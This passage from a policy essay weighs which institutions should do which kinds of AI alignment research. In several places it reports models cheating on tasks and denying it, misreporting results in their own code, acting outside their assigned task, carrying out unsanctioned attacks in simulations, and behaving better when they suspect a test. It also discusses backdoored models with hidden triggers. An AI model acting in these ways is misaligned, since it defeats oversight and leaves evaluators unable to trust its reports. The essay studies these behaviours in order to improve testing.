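The third possibility, the power to punish, has the weakest case, because the institute learns a lot from voluntary cooperation and another regulator could impose the fines. The aviation scheme suggests keeping learning from companies separate from punishing them. Companies would still worry that the institute might pass its findings to that regulator, so the law would have to specify when it must. The institute should always have to report an attack on a real hospital, but not an engineer's hunch about a faulty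 grader.

Officials ask the institute for help partly because it is close by and on their side. They may ask less often if it becomes independent of ministers and publishes whatever it likes. Independence still seems worthwhile for the research teams, while a small group of advisers could stay in the Cabinet Office.

### Research centres as outside assessors

In an October 2026 proposal for the Federation of American Scientists, Mingyan (Iris) Liu suggested a different remedy for the United States. The Defense Department would appoint federally funded research and development centres to check the government's secret tests of AI hacking ability. The candidates include a MITRE centre, a centre at the Institute for Defense Analyses, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. Government agencies would still make the final decision.

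The proposal copies part of FedRAMP, the programme through which federal agencies approve cloud services. Under FedRAMP, cloud companies usually hire and pay their own assessors. Federally funded centres would be more independent, because their agreements with the government restrict outside work. Liu admits that another step would take time and resources, but thinks this is manageable, since the centres already work under defence contracts.

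This would do a lot for independence from companies but much less for independence from ministers, because the Defense Department would choose the assessors and already pays them. Liu counts the assessors' working relationships with the agencies that run the tests as an advantage. Those relationships do help with speed, but an assessor may hesitate to tell a regular customer that its test is wrong. The separation from companies isn't complete either, because the Software Engineering Institute belongs to the university where the chair of OpenAI's safety committee runs a department. That need not disqualify the institute, provided he has no part in its assessments.

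The proposal also covers only hacking, so it would have to be broadened to help with alignment. These centres could do that wider work, as the TrojAI programme on hidden triggers showed. Congress could make them less dependent on the Defense Department by funding the assessments itself, several years at a time, and requiring an unclassified summary whenever an assessor disagrees with the agency whose test it checked.

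## Which research each kind of institution is best placed to do

Anthropic could probably test its own models for misbehaviour better than the UK institute can, because it has the training records, more computing power and the people who built the models. The institute may still be the right place for the work. Under the economic principle of comparative advantage, two organisations should divide tasks according to how much other work each would give up to do them, and the more capable one often gives up more.

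Suppose a company's safety team could finish either 12 studies of training methods or six tests for misbehaviour in a year, and a public laboratory could finish either two studies or four tests. The company is better at both, but it gives up two training studies for each test it runs, while the laboratory gives up only half of one.

| Arrangement | Training studies | Tests |
|---|---|---|
| Both divide their time equally | 7 | 5 |
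| The laboratory only tests, and the company spends a sixth of its time testing | 10 | 5 |

Specialising produces three extra training studies without losing any tests.

Specialising works only if a company uses the time it saves to work on alignment. It might work on its next product instead, and a government can't easily stop it, because a government directs only its own staff and grants. The government should therefore find out what companies will do anyway before deciding what its laboratory can skip. Public researchers who never train a model will also get worse at judging what companies tell them about training, which is a good reason to let them run small training experiments, even if a company would run them better.

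### Five questions about a research problem

A laboratory director won't have figures like those in the example, but five questions give a rough idea of who would give up least:

1. Does the work need the training process of a leading model? If so, it needs a company, or one of the few public laboratories that train large models themselves.
2. Does it need secret knowledge? That points to a national laboratory, or to an institute whose staff have security clearances.
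3. Does it lack a commercial return? Then public or charitable money has to pay for it, whoever does the work.
4. Will it take many years? Universities and national laboratories can wait longest for a result. Companies have release dates, and ministers can reorganise a young institute.
5. Do rivals have to trust the result? That favours a public institute, or a university that doesn't depend on any of the companies concerned.

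The questions about training records and security clearances come first because lacking either can stop a project. The other three concern whether an institution would choose the work, stick with it and be believed. When the answers point to different institutions, the director should try to split the problem into parts.

Alignment research often does have a commercial return. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that companies concentrate their research on pre-release work, including alignment and testing, and give less attention to problems in use, such as bias. Companies do some of the less profitable work, but it has to compete for staff with projects that will obviously make money. A director should therefore judge commercial return problem by problem, because stopping an agent from ignoring its instructions helps a company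 sell products and repeating somebody else's experiment does not.

Trust in research also depends on who is judging it. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) reports interviews about research with human participants, in which several experts questioned the rigour and neutrality of companies' studies. One, a policy manager at a non-profit, pays for student fellowships at universities partly for this reason. But another thought that AI safety researchers were probably prejudiced against traditional academia. A university result might therefore convince a parliament but not the engineers who would have to act on it.

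### Eight research problems

| Problem | Best-placed institution | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| New training methods | Companies | Somebody has to try the method in the training of a leading model |
| Interpretability | Universities | Open-weight models are enough for most basic questions, which may take years |
| Theory of oversight | Universities, with public grants | Proofs need time and specialists, and have little commercial value at first |
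| Independent tests of misaligned behaviour | Public AI institutes | They can see models before release and have no product to sell |
| Comparison across companies | Public AI institutes | Rivals won't show each other their unreleased models |
| Checks on international agreements | Public laboratories in states without frontier companies | Rival powers have to believe the result |
| Nuclear or biological risk tests | National laboratories | A realistic test needs secret knowledge |
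| Replication | Universities, with public grants | It earns companies almost nothing, and students learn from it |

Interpretability is the hardest of these to assign. Companies have strong teams and can study models that outsiders cannot inspect. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) found that company papers on safety and reliability have much more impact than academic ones, measured by total citations. But citations partly reflect fame, and the paper also notes that academics often supply the basic concepts that companies then refine. Universities are at little disadvantage in developing methods for reading a model's internal activity, because this work can start on open-weight models. Company researchers' time is better spent on the next stage, testing whether the methods work on closed models.

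Companies and academics may not hand work over to each other very smoothly. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* found surprisingly few papers with authors from both, although experts often move between them. It also found some evidence that companies published less in 2024 than in 2023, with an especially steep fall at Google DeepMind. If companies publish less, academics will have fewer recent results to check or build on.

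Comparing models across companies is much easier to assign to a public laboratory. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK institute tested five frontier models for cheating on cyber tasks, and all five cheated. Most would not admit it when asked. A company that found this in its own model might think the fault was unusual, and a company that published the same finding about a rival's model would look self-serving. Finding it in all five models suggests a cause the developers share, such as rewarding models for finished tasks.

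Replicating an experiment costs little compared with the damage a wrong result can do. Before building on a new method, a public institute could pay a university group to repeat the main experiment on a different open-weight model. If the method works only on closed models, the institute would have to repeat the experiment itself.

### Does a model behave differently when it can tell it is being tested?

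How often a model suspects it is being tested affects the results of almost every other test of alignment. Suppose a model attacks outsiders in 20% of runs when it doesn't suspect a test, and never when it does. If it suspects a test in 5% of runs, testers will see attacks in 19% of them (0.95 × 20%). If its successor has the same inclinations but suspects a test in 95% of runs, testers will see attacks in only 1% (0.05 × 20%), so the successor will look far safer despite being no better aligned.

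A test can also make a model look worse than it is, because a model that believes its targets are simulated may attack them when it would have left real people alone. The UK institute encountered both problems in its study of Mythos 5 and seven other models.

To find out whether suspecting a test changes a model's behaviour, researchers need to vary how suspicious the model is and keep everything else the same. Reading its reasoning for signs of suspicion isn't enough. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of runs, but when Järviniemi and colleagues asked it what the task was for, it said in 45% of its answers that the task was at least partly a test of alignment. The question may have prompted some of those guesses, so neither figure shows how often the model suspected a test while it was working.

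A university could work out how to do this on open-weight models, which now show enough awareness of tests to be worth studying. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no such awareness to nearly the American level within a few months. DeepSeek's V4 Pro, for example, noted in its reasoning that a scenario was probably fictional. Academics can download V4 Pro, look for the internal activity that accompanies such remarks, suppress it and run the test again. If the model then misbehaves more often, suspecting a test was probably making it behave better. They would also have to suppress some unrelated activity for comparison, since tampering with a model can change its behaviour in many ways.

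Outsiders can also learn something about closed models. In November 2026 an outside researcher gave Claude Fable 5.1 and 5.2 a task that tempts models to cheat, with and without an added sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour (peralice, 2026, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*). Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs without the sentence and 7% with it, while Fable 5.1 cheated in 57% without it and 53% with it. The result is tentative because the experiment took only a couple of days and tried one sentence on one task. Fable 5.2 may also have suspected a test in some of the runs without the sentence, in which case the true effect is larger.

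In the same post, peralice describes nearly concluding that Fable 5.2 had stopped this kind of cheating, because it rarely cheated on most tasks in a wider set. An automated grader had flagged some runs in which the model misreported the numbers in its own code, but the model's explanations made the flags look like false alarms. A student with time to read transcripts closely can catch such misreporting without special access.

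University researchers would get stuck if they needed to know whether a result held for an unreleased model, or how often a closed model treats ordinary work as a possible test. Only the developer could answer the second question, and normally only the developer can look inside a closed model.

Anthropic has already done some of this for Claude Mythos 5.2. An investigator with interpretability tools examined transcripts of the company's automated audit, and a judge model scored each one for whether the audited model had internally treated the situation as a test and let this affect a real choice. The score was high enough to count in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% for Opus 5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) argues that the company says little or nothing about whether suspicion made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. This criticism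 is fair, because a customer can't use the 43% figure to work out how to adjust the rest of Anthropic's results.

The company could find out by suppressing the suspicion and repeating its audit. It could also test copies of the model from different points in training to see when the difference appeared, then look for the tasks that had rewarded it. Records of real use would help too. Järviniemi and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that 0.76% of its internal traffic showed signs that a model thought it was in a simulation. At that rate, the model might treat real people as simulated in 7,600 of every million real tasks.

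Anthropic's work would stall for lack of comparisons and trust. The company can't run the same test on OpenAI's unreleased models, and it benefits if people interpret a low rate of misbehaviour as good alignment. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) candidly lists among its limitations that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes, but an outsider still has to judge how much that matters.

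A public institute could run the university's method on several companies' models, using the same scenarios and keeping some secret. In *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), the UK's AISI tested OpenAI's model before release, with the model's filters against hacking turned off, and compared it with two earlier OpenAI models. An institute can also publish a result that a developer dislikes. But it can't determine why two models differ without information about their training, so Järviniemi and colleagues ask researchers who have that information to continue the work.

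A national laboratory has less to offer here, but it could help in two ways. It could build tests on real equipment, such as an isolated copy of a power station's control network, so that the tests contained fewer signs of simulation. It could also produce models whose hidden behaviour is already known, as public laboratories did in the TrojAI programme. Its staff would train some models to behave well only when their input contained signs of a test, and leave others unmodified. The university could then check whether its method distinguished the two groups. The laboratory would still need the university's method and the companies' models to make use of its expensive test site and artificial examples.

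The investigation of the UK institute's July incident shows how some of this cooperation can work. Mythos 5 had acted outside its task in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute and the company agreed that a few researchers on each side could read the complete transcripts and a larger group could read redacted ones. They discussed their findings but published separate analyses. The institute was also giving METR, a non-profit evaluator, access for an independent review. An academic with a way to suppress suspicion could join a future investigation on similar terms.

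### Proposals for dividing the work

The AI Security Institute sees part of its role as mapping out alignment problems for academics and companies to solve. To do this, it needs staff who understand the research, as well as money to fund other people's work.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri, writing in November 2026, would change the emphasis. They think the institute's work on unreleased models has been very effective but that it can no longer count on getting them, and that other public bodies and American non-profits increasingly do similar work. They want it to spend more of its effort on the British assurance industry, meaning the firms that check AI systems for customers and regulators. The institute would do three things for these firms:

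- maintain Inspect, its free testing software, as a common standard, so that new firms wouldn't have to write their own;
- help the government decide what checks to require when it buys AI for critical services; and
- set requirements that Britain's national accreditation body could use to certify firms.

According to government figures, the industry adds more than £1 billion a year to the economy and could be worth nearly £20 billion by 2030 with the right support. In *Assuring Growth*, Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways had earlier proposed that the government attract public and private investment into this technology, including tools for alignment.

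The plan suits capability and security tests better than alignment tests. A firm can follow a fixed procedure to check whether a model leaks customer data. Finding out whether a model will misbehave when it gets the chance is much harder, and the AI Security Institute describes tests for this as "still nascent". Certifying a model as aligned would be premature while the best models can recognise the tests. The institute would also be helping an industry grow while setting its rules, and firms whose customers are AI developers have a reason to be lenient with them.

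Cavanaugh and Camilleri also want the institute to become a centre for research on verification, or ways to check that countries and companies are keeping their promises about AI. For example, if two governments agree that a data centre may run existing models but not train new ones, an inspector has to confirm this without copying the models or reading customers' messages. Verification checks the behaviour of developers rather than models, so it is not quite alignment research, but it could make enforceable an agreement to slow AI development to give alignment research more time. Cavanaugh and Camilleri argue that Britain could be an "honest broker" because the institute belongs to neither AI superpower.

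That argument is sound, although Chinese officials may not regard a close American ally as neutral. Britain does have relevant experience. Tom Milton recalls in *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification* that Britain held mock weapons inspections at its own sensitive sites around 1990 to learn whether a country could prove it was keeping an agreement without giving away secrets. The institute could do something similar by trying to disguise a training run as ordinary use and seeing whether an outside team noticed. Milton estimates that the world has spent less than £15 million on this kind of research and has only about 15 engineers working on it full time. He discloses that he runs a company that develops verification technology, so he has an interest in more funding. But if his figures are roughly right, a few million pounds would make a large difference.

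Milton disagrees with Cavanaugh and Camilleri about whether the institute should give grants. Milton wants it to fund early work on verification at universities, non-profits and companies. Cavanaugh and Camilleri say the institute's technical staff are its most important asset, and warn against overstretching them by, for example, "becoming a research funder". They propose that it work with the funding agency ARIA by helping to choose priorities and lending its technical teams.

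The UK AI Security Institute already funds research, and the Alignment Project's record is the best argument for that role. Greenberg reported in *UK AI Security Institute Launches New £15M Project* that Anthropic, Amazon and the Canadian institute supported the project from the start. The project has since backed the study that found a serious weakness in alignment midtraining. A general research council might not have known which questions to ask or persuaded companies to contribute.

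Choosing the grants probably didn't take much staff time either. If staff spent an hour on each of the 800 applications and 20 hours on each of the 101 they shortlisted, that would total 2,820 hours, less than two people's work for a year. Managing the grants afterwards takes more time, but even four or five people would be a small part of a technical staff of over 100. The effect on in-house research depends more on which staff do this work, because an administrator can check a budget but only the few people who could have written a proof about debate can review it.

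Cavanaugh and Camilleri therefore have a better argument against the institute running the whole grant process than against it giving grants. The institute could write the questions and review the shortlist, while ARIA or UKRI handled budgets, contracts and reports. The departures to Resolution make this division of work more attractive, because the institute now has fewer experts to do both jobs. But handing everything to another funder would waste the institute's main advantage, knowing where an argument for a model's safety fails.

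Governments could also contract out more of the testing. An online list, *Examples of governments doing good in house or contracted*, suggests this would probably work for evaluations. Contracting is a sensible way to run a test that somebody has already designed, but it is less suitable for a new investigation because nobody can write a precise specification for a fault they don't yet understand.

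### Large states, middle powers and small states

A large state such as the United States or China could do most of the research in the table on its own, because it has companies that train frontier models, large public laboratories and the money to support universities. Its public laboratories have a comparative advantage in work that needs secret knowledge and in checking its own companies' models. They are badly placed to compare those models with a rival country's, because the rival will distrust the result. The EU has a large state's market and legal powers, but no company on the scale of OpenAI or Anthropic. Its most distinctive contribution would be evidence that it legally required companies to provide.

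States without frontier companies of their own, such as Britain, Canada and Australia, have good universities and can afford a capable institute, but they need someone else's permission to test leading models. Chatham House's *What the UK government should do on AI and tech policy* (2026) advises Britain to build national strengths and alliances that give a middle power leverage. For alignment research, this favours work that could continue if access stopped, such as theory, interpretability on open-weight models and verification. Independent testing is still worth doing while access lasts, since few others can do it.

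These states can also share the testing. The AI Security Institute announced a closer partnership with Australia's institute in May 2026 and a joint statement with Germany in June. If three institutes had the same unreleased model for 30 days, each could do a third of the runs needed to catch a rare fault. They would need to agree on the settings beforehand and get the developer's permission to combine their results.

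A small state that copied the UK institute would have too little money for each area of research. With £2 million a year, it could either employ about 12 researchers at the top of the British pay scale, with nothing left for computing, or award four grants of the Alignment Project's average size. Grants are usually the better choice if the country has one or two strong university groups. It could also join a shared fund, as Canada did with the Alignment Project. That fund's other backers include philanthropies such as Schmidt Sciences, according to Research Connect's *AI Security Institute Opens £15 Million Funding Programme*, so a small contribution can help support a project that the country couldn't pay for alone.

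Some small states have international ties or language skills that money can't easily buy. Singapore brought American and Chinese researchers together in 2025 and has led tests of models in several languages. A government whose citizens speak a language that AI companies neglect could write a few hundred good test cases in that language and give them to a larger institute to run. It would still need two or three specialists of its own to check the translations and explain the results to ministers.
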